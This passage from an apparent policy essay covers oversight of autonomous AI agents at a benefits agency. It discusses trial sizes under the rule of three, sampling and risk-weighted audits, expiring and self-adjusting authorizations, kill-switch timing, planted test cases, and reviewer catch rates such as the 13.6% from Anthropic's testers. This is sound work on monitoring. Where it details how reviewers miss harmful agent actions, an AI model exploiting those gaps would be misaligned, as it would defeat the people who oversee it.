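If Doctronic completes phase one and none of the 250 patients suffers serious harm, the state can work out how high the true harm rate could still be.

If a system seriously harms a share *p* of patients, the chance that any one patient is unharmed is 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* patients in a row are unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this falls to about 5% once *p* × *n* reaches 3. A trial with no failures therefore gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

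harm rate ≤ about 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 patients the limit is 1.2%, or 3 in 250. For the 1,250 patients in phases one and two together, it is 0.24%, and for 3,000 cases it is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that.

With 100,000 account changes a day at the benefits agency, a limit of 0.1% would still allow 100 seriously harmful changes a day, 10 times as many as the agents really make. To lower the limit to the true rate of 1 in 10,000, the agency would need 30,000 cases without a serious harm.

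The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass a trial with no failures.

| True harm rate | 250 cases | 1,250 cases | 3,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% | 5% | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 74% | 5% |

A trial of 250 cases can expose a system that harms several patients in every hundred. But it can barely distinguish a system that harms 1 in 1,000 from one that harms 1 in 10,000, because both would usually pass.

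These limits hold only if reviewers recognize every failure. If they catch a share *c* of failures, the limit rises to about 3 ÷ (*n* × *c*). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the limit on the harm rate after 250 clean cases would be nearly 9%. Utah's physicians surely caught a larger share, but nobody has measured how much larger.

The cases also have to resemble later ones. Early users of an AI refill service may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later users, and people who want to misuse the system may not have found it yet. Three renewals from one patient also provide less information than one renewal from each of three patients.

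Changing the system also weakens the evidence from earlier reviews. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many escalations too cautious. That might well help patients, but the AI would stop escalating cases in which it previously detected a problem, and the earlier reviews would apply to a version no longer in use. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, has warned of this kind of scope creep in Utah.

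### How much evidence to ask for

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) have been slower than Utah to plan a handover. *Pegasus AI Studio* describes three levels of autonomy for agents on their scientific computing platform of the same name. At "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. At "approve", it acts but needs a person's confirmation for riskier steps. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. They haven't moved any class of actions to autopilot, because they want evidence that an agent can carry out that class reliably without human correction. Reading files and editing a user's own project already need no approval, so in practice they have exempted the actions that seemed safest and kept review for the rest.

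One candidate for autopilot is resubmitting a computing job after the agent has repaired it. In one case, an agent diagnosed two failed attempts to reconstruct an image of a black hole, rebuilt the missing software with the user's approval and resubmitted the job, which then completed all 55 of its parts. The developers' other case studies ended well too. But they chose the cases themselves, and four successes in four attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

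To collect better evidence, the platform records each failed job, whether the user asked the agent for help, and how the next attempt went. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The developers limit how often this question appears so that users don't learn to dismiss it. They had no answers to analyze when they wrote the paper, and most users so far were the developers themselves and close collaborators.

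Their principle is sound, but it doesn't specify a number of cases. Utah set a number of patients but no standard for the results. An authorizing body should set both before it sees any results.

For small payment adjustments, the benefits agency might require good evidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 is seriously harmful. It could start by giving the agents 1,000 of the 18,500 daily adjustments and having a team of nine share the work of reviewing every one before it takes effect. Caseworkers would handle the rest as before. After 30 working days, the agency would have 30,000 reviewed cases at a cost of $90,000, less than it would spend on two days of reviewing all 18,500.

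The agency could collect 30,000 cases in two days if it gave the agents everything at once, but then it would test them only on cases from those two days. A month of cases includes payday, the end of the month and perhaps a redesigned form. Even a month won't include the annual change in payment rates, so the agency should bring back full review for a while when the rates change.

If the agency demanded a perfect record, it would also reject good agents. In the earlier breakdown of its work, 1 small adjustment in 18,500 was seriously harmful, which is well within the standard. Agents that good would still make at least one seriously harmful adjustment in about four out of five trials of 30,000 cases. The agency could instead run a longer trial and hold agents to the same standard, allowing one serious harm in about 47,000 cases or two in about 63,000. If it set the number allowed only after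 seeing the results, a manager under pressure could keep raising it.

### Checking a sample afterwards

Once the agents work without prior review, the agency can run a sampling audit, in which people examine a random selection of completed changes. Nine auditors spending 3 minutes on each change could check 1,000 a day, or 1% of the total.

If 1 in 10,000 changes were harmful, auditors who recognized every harmful change they checked would find one every 10 days on average. By the rule of three, they would need 30,000 checks, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. By then the agents would have made about 300 harmful changes.

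Sampling finds common problems much sooner, but the number of people harmed by then is the same:

| Harm rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 1,000 checks a day | Harmful changes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 300 |

The last column stays constant because a higher harm rate produces victims and discoveries at the same faster pace. What matters is the share of changes that auditors check and how many errors they catch:

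harmful changes before a 95% chance of finding one ≈ 3 ÷ (share checked × catch rate)

Utah's phase three would check 5 to 10% of renewals. If physicians recognized every serious error, some 30 to 60 patients could come to serious harm before the state had a 95% chance that the sample included one of them. (Complaints or a pharmacist might reveal the problem sooner.)

Checking a fixed percentage of cases is a reasonable way to limit how many people an undetected fault can harm, but it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of the harm rate, because precision depends on the number of cases checked. If Doctronic handled 2,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 100, and finding no harm in them would show only that the harm rate was below about 3%. With 100,000 renewals, the sample would contain 5,000, and the same result would lower that limit to about 0.06%. While volume is low, a regulator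 should require a minimum number of checks as well as a percentage.

Careless auditing makes the delay much longer. If auditors at the benefits agency caught only 13.6% of harmful changes, they would need about 221,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. That would take more than seven months, during which the agents would make about 2,200 harmful changes.

Auditors can spend longer on each case than the people who approve actions in advance, because nobody is waiting for their decision, and they can also see what happened next. Suppose a 3-minute check catches 13.6% of harmful changes, while a 15-minute check with a phone call to the claimant catches 80%. In an hour, an auditor could make 20 quick checks or four careful ones. The careful checks would find slightly more harm, since they are equivalent to 3.2 perfect checks and the quick ones to 2.7. The agency would also disturb far fewer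 claimants' files.

Timing also affects whether an audit can prevent harm. The agency's authorization delays payment changes until the next month, so an auditor who finds a wrong cut within a few days can reverse it before the claimant loses any money. Under Utah's schedule, a physician who reviews renewals once a month may not discover a mistake until the patient has finished a 30-day supply. Address corrections at the agency take effect immediately, so auditing them can protect only later claimants.

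For the same reason, finding one harmful change is useful mainly if other errors share its cause. If the 10 harmful changes a day have 10 unrelated causes, the audit helps one claimant, but the agency learns little about the other nine.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

Auditors could find more harm by focusing on the changes most likely to cause it. Suppose a model scores each change for risk, and the 5,000 riskiest changes contain six of the day's 10 harmful ones, while the other 95,000 contain four. The agency can make 1,000 checks, divided between the two groups, and for simplicity we assume its auditors recognize every harmful change they check.

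| How auditors choose 1,000 changes | Harmful changes found per day among the riskiest 5,000 | Harmful changes found per day among the other 95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all changes | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All from the riskiest group | 1.2 | 0 |
| 800 from the riskiest group, 200 from the rest | 0.96 | 0.008 |

Checking only the riskiest group finds 12 times as much harm as a purely random sample, but it leaves out every change the model rates as safe. If a software update made 1% of those changes harmful, the agents would harm 950 more claimants a day and the auditors would miss them all. If the auditors also checked 200 of those changes at random each day, they would have an 87% chance of finding a harmful one on the first day.

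The mixed sample finds a fifth fewer problems in the riskiest group, but it protects against the risk model's mistakes. This is a good trade, especially if the risk model and the agents come from the same developer and may share a blind spot. For the same reason, the 200 random checks should include changes that the agency's automated check approved without flagging any concerns.

Risk-weighted samples need care in reporting. If auditors find one harmful change in 1,000 checks, mostly of risky cases, it would be wrong to tell the public that the agents harm 1 claimant in 1,000. The agency should calculate each group separately:

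estimated harmful changes in a group = harmful changes found ÷ share of the group checked

In a month, auditors who checked 16% of the riskiest group might find 29 harmful changes. Dividing by 0.16 gives an estimate of about 181, close to the true number of 180. In the other group, they would probably find none in 6,000 checks. By the rule of three, that group could still contain up to about 48 harmful changes a day, so the agency would know much less about it than about the riskiest group.

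### When errors are common

Errors were common at Michigan's unemployment agency, unlike at the benefits agency, where they are hard to find because they are rare. In October 2013 the Michigan agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's account of their earnings didn't match an employer's, the system could issue a fraud finding without anyone examining the case. One method spread the quarterly pay an employer reported evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which made people appear to have earned wages while they were out of work. MiDAS sent claimants questionnaires, often to online accounts they no longer checked, and treated a failure to respond as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits.

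The system made such findings for nearly two years. When the state reviewed them, it found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong. Even among the other 22,600 or so, which had involved a person at some stage, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the figures don't show how much human involvement helped.

A small audit would have been enough to discover this. If an auditor had properly investigated two automated findings chosen at random, the chance that both were correct would have been about 2%. Even auditors who caught only 13.6% of the errors would have had a 95% chance of finding one after reviewing 25 cases. A few days of auditing in the first month could have spared tens of thousands of people an accusation of fraud.

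However, the investigation would have had to go beyond the computer's records because, as with Robodebt, checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. An auditor could have found out which weeks a claimant had worked by phoning them or asking an employer for the weekly payroll.

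## Renewing, narrowing and withdrawing the authorization

MiDAS used a bad method from the start, but an authorization that is sound when the benefits agency writes it can become unsound later without anyone breaking a rule. The developer may replace the model behind the agents, or employers may start reporting pay in a new format. Staff may discover that a function for correcting addresses is useful for something else. The written limits stay the same, but they now apply to a situation that the people who approved them did not assess.

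### Whether old permission expires

Biobanks have a version of this problem. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who want donors to choose how biobanks ask for their consent, argue in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020) that changes in research methods, purposes, types of data and governance undermine broad consent over time. UK Biobank has changed its governance, according to *Consent and its discontents*, by replacing the independent council that oversaw its ethical rules with an in-house body.

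Manson (2020), in *The case against meta-consent*, points out that Ploug and Holm would let donors choose broad consent as one option. If broad consent expires, the biobank has to keep going back to those donors too, which may cost even more than dynamic consent. Ploug and Holm answer that a national consent platform would avoid the expense. Manson's objection is about the cost of asking again, so it doesn't show that old permission remains valid.

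The age of an authorization may matter less than what has changed since it was granted. Ikhane, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *When does broad consent expire?*, interviewed people in Ibadan, Nigeria, where residents began giving samples to a genetics project in 2001. Scientists can now turn such samples into stem cells, a technique that didn't exist when the donors agreed. Some of the 31 participants wanted researchers to renew consent every five years, one suggested a limit of 20 years, and another thought the original consent would last 50 or 100. Several tied renewal to changes in technology. Ikhane and colleagues conclude that a use the donors couldn't have anticipated needs new consent even if the old consent is recent, while a familiar use can continue for decades if the community reaffirms it. This was a small group answering hypothetical questions, but the same distinction applies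 to the agency. A new model in the second week could undermine its authorization more than two uneventful years would.

The objection that asking again is too difficult is much weaker for the agency, because its permission came from one authorizing body, which can reconsider it at its next meeting. Researchers can't ask the Ibadan donors again because they gave their samples anonymously, and UK Biobank would have to write to half a million people.

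Donors, however, can leave it to the biobank to notice when something has changed. For *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants about whether consent given some 15 years earlier covered tissue stored with their medical records. Many hadn't known the tissue existed, yet they didn't want UK Biobank to ask again, because they saw such decisions as its job. At the agency, the authorizing body is responsible for those decisions.

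*Respecting Autonomy Over Time* cites international guidance that researchers should seek consent again when a study changes materially, and periodically if it runs long. An authorizing body can apply both rules by listing the changes that require a new decision and setting an end date. It can also have software adjust the agents' authority as the evidence changes.

### Permits with an end date

The Clean Water Act limits general permits to five years. The Army Corps' previous nationwide permits expired in March 2026, when the current set replaced them. If the Corps had done nothing, builders would have had to apply for individual permits. A single project can be approved by default if the Corps doesn't respond within 45 days, but a nationwide permit can't be extended that way.

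A renewal deadline makes a regulator decide whether to keep a permit, but it doesn't ensure that the regulator reconsiders the permit's terms. In its 2026 permits, the Corps still counts each pipeline crossing separately, despite years of objections. But renewal lets a regulator shorten the term of a permit it has begun to doubt. In 1996 the Corps renewed Permit 26, which had allowed too much damage to small streams, for only two years while it worked on narrower replacements.

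UK Biobank's ethics approval also runs in five-year terms, according to the ethics statement in *Genetic variants affect diurnal glucose levels throughout the day*. The ethics committee renewed it in 2016 and 2021, when institutions could still download participants' data to their own computers. Data security may not have been the committee's main concern, but neither renewal closed the security gap that led to the 2026 breach.

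A five-year term would be far too long for the agency. The Corps expects builders to use its permits about 53,400 times a year, or 267,000 times over five years. The agency's AI agents would make that many account changes in less than three days. Even a one-year term would cover 36.5 million account changes, so the agency also needs a way to respond if circumstances change before the term ends.

### Approving future changes in advance

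The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to deal with AI medical devices whose makers want to keep improving them. A significant change to a device usually requires a new submission. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, however, the FDA approves a described set of future changes when it authorizes the device. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the plan's contents:

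- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer expects to make.
- **Modification protocol:** the data, retraining methods, tests and update procedures for each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. Plans are optional.
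2. FDA reviewers and the manufacturer revise the plan together. If they can't resolve its problems, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the FDA may authorize the device without it.
3. The FDA names the plan's title and version in its authorization letter, so there is no doubt about what it approved.
4. When the manufacturer wants to make a change, it checks whether the plan lists that change. If so, it follows the protocol and tests the result.
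5. If the result meets the pass marks, the manufacturer can release the change without a new submission. It documents the work and updates the labeling.
6. If the plan doesn't list the change, or the result fails a test, the ordinary rules apply. The manufacturer will usually need a new submission.

The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan lets the manufacturer make the system faster as long as its accuracy stays at or above a set level. A retrained version that runs 20% faster and is equally accurate needs no new submission. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

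The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA advises manufacturers to list only a few. They may include automatic updates, though it helps to limit how far those can go. If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it needs authorization for the new device and has to establish the plan again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three components.

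The EU has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change during the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so a provider could write a very broad one, much as the agency could authorize its agents to "maintain accounts".

### An update made under a plan

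Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Its first version used only the scan, and the second adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan set a limit in advance that the second version could be no more than 10 percentage points worse, both in detecting the disease and in clearing people who don't have it.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new one detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. These improvements could be chance, but the test only required good evidence that the new version wasn't much worse. (Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.)

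A margin like this is dangerous if a manufacturer compares each version only with the one before. Three updates that each lost 9 points could lower a device's accuracy from 90% to 63% without failing a test. The FDA therefore wants the impact assessment to compare each modified version with the unmodified device. The benefits agency should likewise compare every replacement with its original model.

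It would also need a far smaller margin. If agents seriously harm 1 claimant in 10,000, a new model with a rate 0.1 percentage points higher would harm 11 times as many.

To compare two models cheaply, the agency could run both on 30,000 past payment adjustments and have caseworkers examine only the cases where the models disagreed. The two versions of Fibresolve agreed on 96.7% of patients. If the agency's models agreed at the same rate, caseworkers would have 990 cases to examine. At 15 minutes each, the work would cost about $15,000, compared with $90,000 for reviewing all 30,000. This method would miss any mistake that both models made, so the agency would still need random audits.

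The agency's own plan could let the developer install a new version of the same model once that version passed this comparison. The authorizing body would have to decide whether the agents could assess a new kind of income.

### How many manufacturers use the plans

Few manufacturers have such a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

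The counts conflict. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. Added to the 28 from 2024, that makes 50, more than Dabek's total for three years. The FDA's public records may partly explain the conflict, since its database and its summaries of individual devices didn't match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices in that review. By any of these counts, most manufacturers still don't have a plan.

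Dabek and colleagues don't know why uptake is so low. One plausible reason is that tests are hard to write for software that doesn't exist yet. An agency might have the same difficulty, and it shouldn't authorize future changes if it can't say how to test them.

The plans also do little about changes in the device's surroundings. In the public summaries of the radiology devices, the reviewers found no continuous monitoring of performance and no preset level of decline that would trigger retraining. If a hospital bought a new scanner or started treating older patients, the software could perform worse even though its manufacturer had changed nothing.

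### When the use grows but the wording doesn't

Scope creep occurs when agents gradually do more under an approval without a new decision to allow it. Utah considered and approved its later agreement for AI acne prescriptions separately, so that expansion wasn't scope creep. Scope creep could arise less visibly from the original prescription renewals.

Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, takes the case for the pilot seriously because many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor, and doctors often handle renewal requests without pay. But according to Stanford Law School's summary of that analysis, published under the same title (2026), doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Automatic renewal could remove that reason for a visit.

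Mello's concern here is preventive care, but it suggests how an approved service can take on a larger role. One 90-day renewal covers a patient until an appointment, while four in a row cover almost a year. Without a limit on successive renewals, the AI could replace the appointment altogether, even if each renewal is correct and within the rules.

An authorizing body at the agency could record how it expects people to use each class of actions and compare that with actual use. The agency expected 18,500 small payment adjustments a day. If that number doubled, the agents would harm twice as many claimants even at the same harm rate. The agency could require a new decision whenever a class grew 25% beyond its estimate. It should also track the mix of cases, since a new use could replace an old one without changing the total.

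### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes having software narrow or restore an agent's authority whenever the evidence for it changes. A person or organization first sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed. Below the ceiling, a change can spread as follows:

change in conditions → change in applicable evidence → change in supported claims → change in authority

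Evidence can remain valid but no longer apply to new cases. Suppose the benefits agency reviewed 30,000 payment adjustments and concluded that its agents seriously harmed fewer than 1 claimant in 10,000. If every case used the old earnings form, the result wouldn't apply to a new form. The software would send adjustments based on the new form to caseworkers and let the agents continue with the old one. Once caseworkers had reviewed enough new forms, the agents could handle those adjustments too.

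This works only if someone has recorded that the evidence depends on the form. If the agency didn't know that its agents relied on the position of a date on the page, a new layout wouldn't trigger a review. A fixed end date helps because people then have to review the authorization even if nobody has identified a reason to.

Shajari would also let authority expand again as evidence improves. The agency should be more cautious about expanding authority than about narrowing it, since an error in the evidence could restore permission just when the agents were doing harm. Software could narrow the agents' authority immediately but restore it only after a person confirms the change.

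So far, Shajari has tested the system only on simulated trading. The tests show that the software follows its rules in that setting, but not that it prevents harm in a working institution.

The design does handle actions that were approved before permission was withdrawn but haven't yet been carried out. Each version of an agent's authority has a number, which Shajari calls an epoch. In one example, an agent gets approval for a trade under version 41, but while the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit and a new version, 42. The program that carries out trades rejects the order because its version number is out of date. Without that check, the program would execute a trade that the agent no longer had permission to make.

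### Stopping agents that are already running

An authorizing body also has to decide who may stop the agents. Under the Clean Water Act, the Corps can revoke a general permit after offering a public hearing. This is fair to builders who have made plans around the permit, but claimants could lose money while the benefits agency held a meeting. Any auditor or caseworker who finds a serious pattern of errors should be able to suspend the class at once, and only the authorizing body should be able to restart it. (In Utah, the medical board could ask the state to suspend the prescription pilot but couldn't order it.)

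Delay is expensive at the agents' speed. They make about 4,167 changes an hour, so a four-hour delay lets about 16,700 more through. The harm depends on what has gone wrong:

| Delay before the agents stop | Further changes | Seriously harmful at 1 in 10,000 | Seriously harmful at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 69 | Almost none | 0.7 |
| 1 hour | 4,167 | 0.4 | 42 |
| 4 hours | 16,700 | 1.7 | 167 |
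| Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 267,000 | 27 | 2,667 |

For rare errors, finding the problem takes much longer than stopping it. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the agency's audits may take a month to reveal the problem, so a four-hour delay in stopping it makes little difference. At 1 in 100, the same delay would increase the number of victims by more than half, from the 300 or so harmed before auditors noticed.

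How quickly an order takes effect depends on where the agents' permission is kept. If each agent carries a pass that lasts an hour, some could keep making changes for up to an hour after the agency withdraws permission. If the payment system checks a central record before every change, the order takes effect almost immediately. The agents make little more than one change a second, so a computer can easily handle these checks. If the record is unavailable, the payment system should refuse the change.

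If the agency withdrew permission, it would also need to stop the payment adjustments already in the queue, because they don't take effect until the next month. By the last day of a 30-day month, the queue would hold 555,000 small adjustments, over 30 times as many changes as the agents make in four hours. If the agency let these go through, most of the month's errors would still reach claimants.

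Cancelling the whole queue would also be a mistake. If half the adjustments were increases, nearly 280,000 people would miss money they were due. The agency should record the model, the form and the version of the authorization behind each change so that it can hold only the suspect changes.

Some tasks will be half finished when an authorization is withdrawn. Suppose two claimants move in together, and an agent has closed their separate accounts but not yet opened a joint one. An immediate stop would leave both without income. The agent should have opened the joint account first, but the agency also needs a rule for interrupted work. It could let the agent finish, have the completed steps reversed, or hand the case to a caseworker. Corps regulations generally give builders 12 months to finish work under way when a nationwide permit ends. A caseworker's decision within a day would suit the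 agency better.

Other effects cannot be undone, such as a misdirected letter that someone has already read. If a thief has emptied a bank account, the agency can repay the claimant but may never recover the money. Withdrawing the authorization should therefore include searching for everyone the fault has already affected, since they may not know why their payment changed.

Finally, staff have to do the agents' work while the agents are suspended. Reviewing all 18,500 small payment adjustments each day would take 155 people, but under the earlier plan the agency employs only 71 reviewers, who already have other cases. A manager may therefore hesitate to suspend the agents even with good reason. The agency could make suspension easier by training other staff in advance and by suspending only the affected kind of change.

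### How often to renew

Frequent renewal would shorten the time that an outdated authorization stays in force, but it could also lead people to renew out of habit. One UK Biobank participant told Thompson and colleagues in a focus group that if researchers asked every time, people would "get bored and just go yeah it's OK". The focus groups probably attracted unusually committed participants, who may have been readier than most to trust the biobank, but committee members can also get bored with repeated requests.

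Suppose the agency has 40 authorized classes, and its authorizing body spends three hours a month on renewals. The body can give each class four and a half minutes if it renews them all monthly, or 54 minutes if it renews them once a year.

The body also needs new evidence to consider when it meets. Even if auditors spent all their 1,000 daily checks on one class and found no serious harm in a week, they could conclude only that the harm rate was probably below about 1 in 2,300. A weekly meeting would therefore have little new evidence about rare harms, although weekly monitoring could still reveal common ones.

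A year is a reasonable term for small payment adjustments. The court that oversees some US foreign surveillance also reviews it yearly. A newly authorized class might start with three months. A new model, a redesigned form or unexpected growth should lead to an earlier renewal decision. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, the department that runs the agents should have to present new audit results and explain any large difference between expected and actual use. Someone outside the department should argue for narrowing the class.

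If the body misses the deadline, the permission should end. The agency's authorization for payment adjustments expires on June 30, 2027, so the agents would stop making them on July 1. Because July adjustments don't affect payments until August, the body would have most of July to decide before the pause caused any claimant to receive the wrong amount.

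## Telling a working authorization from a hollow one

The benefits agency could write narrow limits, install an automated check, audit samples and renew its authorization every year without changing anything its agents do. Knight Capital, for example, had a written $2 million limit that didn't stop its trades. A legislator or a claimants' lawyer couldn't tell from the documents whether the agency's safeguards had any effect.

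### Four tests

An outsider can ask for evidence of four things:

1. **Exclusion:** the authorization rules out something that the agents could do and might do.
2. **Independent discovery:** the authorizing body learns of breaches from someone other than the operator, meaning the department or company that runs the agents.
3. **Planted cases:** when someone hides known-bad actions among real ones, the reviewers or checks catch most of them.
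4. **Consequences:** what the body learned has led it to narrow, refuse or withdraw an authorization.

A rule that forbids benefits agents to trade shares has no effect, because they have no means of doing so. A rule against cutting a payment by more than half restricts them only if a program enforces it. The outsider should ask a tester to submit a 51% cut for an invented claimant and see whether the payment system rejects it. A log of past refusals is weaker evidence, because an empty log could mean that the agents never attempted a forbidden cut or that nobody switched on the check.

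Independent discovery matters because operators may not know about a breach, or may prefer not to report it. An anonymous researcher, not the hospitals whose projects the data came from, told UK Biobank that participants' data was for sale. At the agency, the body could hear directly from claimants and from auditors who draw their own samples from the raw records.

A small or new class of actions could fail the test of consequences because its record is spotless. But even in the classes that the agency's plan hands to its agents, about three changes a day are seriously harmful, or nearly 1,100 a year. If a year of audits there led to no change in the rules, probably nobody found the harm or nobody acted on it.

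### Why approval rates settle nothing

Operators often offer an approval rate as evidence instead. Critics treat a high one as proof of rubber-stamping, and defenders say it shows that the requests were good. The arithmetic supports neither:

approval rate = (1 − harm rate) × (1 − false refusal rate) + harm rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate appears only in the last term of the approval rate formula, where it is multiplied by the harm rate. If 1 in 10,000 changes is harmful, a reviewer who goes from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by 0.01 percentage points. The rest of the approval rate depends on the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless changes that the reviewer refuses.

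Suppose two reviewers each refuse 3% of harmless changes, and the agency plants 50 harmful changes among those each reviewer checks. The careful reviewer catches 40 and the careless one catches 7.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate on real changes | 96.99% | 97.00% |
| Planted changes caught | 40 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Estimated catch rate | 80% | 14% |
| 95% confidence interval | 67% to 89% | 7% to 26% |
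| Harmful changes stopped per day if every reviewer did as well | 8 | 1.4 |

The approval rates are almost identical, while the confidence intervals don't come close to overlapping. (They come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation in small samples. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number planted and *z* = 1.96, the limits are (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).)

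A change in the approval rate is no easier to interpret, because the rate rises both when the agents improve and when the reviewers stop reading.

### Planting cases routinely

Without planted cases, the agency would wait roughly 19 years for a reviewer to meet 50 seriously harmful changes, since one comes up about every 83 working days. Reviewing 50 planted changes takes two and a half hours.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a planted-case test, and such tests are much older than AI agents. Airport scanners can add a gun's image to the X-ray of an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied for subsidized health insurance under 12 invented identities, and the federal marketplace approved 11 of them. Twelve is a small sample, but the result still suggests a catch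 rate below about 35%.

Planting more cases narrows the confidence interval. If reviewers catch 80% of the cases the agency plants, the interval runs from 49% to 94% with 10 cases and from 74% to 85% with 200. Fifty cases are enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a bad one, but not to distinguish a catch rate of 75% from one of 85%.

The agency should plant test cases wherever it relies on a person or system to notice harm: the automated check, the exceptions sent to caseworkers, and the auditors' samples. It could use invented claimants, or have the system cancel a planted change before it reaches a real account. Staff should know that planting happens but not which cases are planted.

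The results can still mislead. The department that runs the agents may pick easy cases, so an outsider should choose them, preferably from mistakes that agents have really made. Planting one case a week would also make harm about 17 times more common in a reviewer's work than it naturally is. This may keep the reviewer alert, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the planting continues. Planted cases can also test only for kinds of mistakes that someone has already thought of, so the agency needs complaints and random audits to find others.

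### A court that approves categories of surveillance

Section 702, which Congress added to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, is one of the longest-running tests of a class authorization. It lets the government obtain the emails, calls and messages of foreigners outside the United States from American communications companies without a court order for each target.

Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) once a year. These describe the kinds of intelligence the agencies want, and come with rules for choosing targets, handling what the agencies collect and searching it. The court's 11 judges decide whether the package complies with the law and the Constitution. They can approve it for up to a year, limit it or refuse it. So far they have approved certifications on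 foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, illegal drugs.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the director's office (ODNI) estimates that the class authorization covered 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023. Other parts of the Act, which require a judge to find probable cause for each target, covered about 606 targets in 2025, so the class authorization covered about 577 times as many.

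The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect the messages that Americans exchange with targets. The FBI receives data on about 3% of the targets and can search it for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Most of the controversy concerns these searches. Under the court's rules, anyone who runs one needs specific grounds to expect that it will find foreign intelligence.

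### The record of improper searches

For several years, oversight found no significant problems with the FBI's searches, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Around 2016, lawyers in the department's National Security Division noticed a sharp rise in improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the rule. One tool let users run a long list of names at once, so a single mistake could produce thousands of violations. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, mentions more than 70,000 improper searches in March 2017 connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings. Other improper searches covered protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center,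 a civil liberties group.

In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The FBI then made staff record a reason for each search of an American. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Under further pressure from the court, the FBI required advance approval for sensitive searches and later introduced penalties for careless ones.

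Congress wrote many of these measures into law in April 2024 and added others. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every FBI search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, the FBI may no longer search the data solely for evidence of a crime.

The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The error rate also fell. FISC's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes audits in which 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9%) broke the rule. That low average obscured a failure in one division, where 46 of 396 searches (11.6%) broke the rule. The division ran 2% of the audited searches but made 27% of the mistakes.

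Fewer searches aren't necessarily better. Several officials told the DOJ OIG they worried that staff were avoiding searches they should run and might miss a threat.

### Searches that nobody counted

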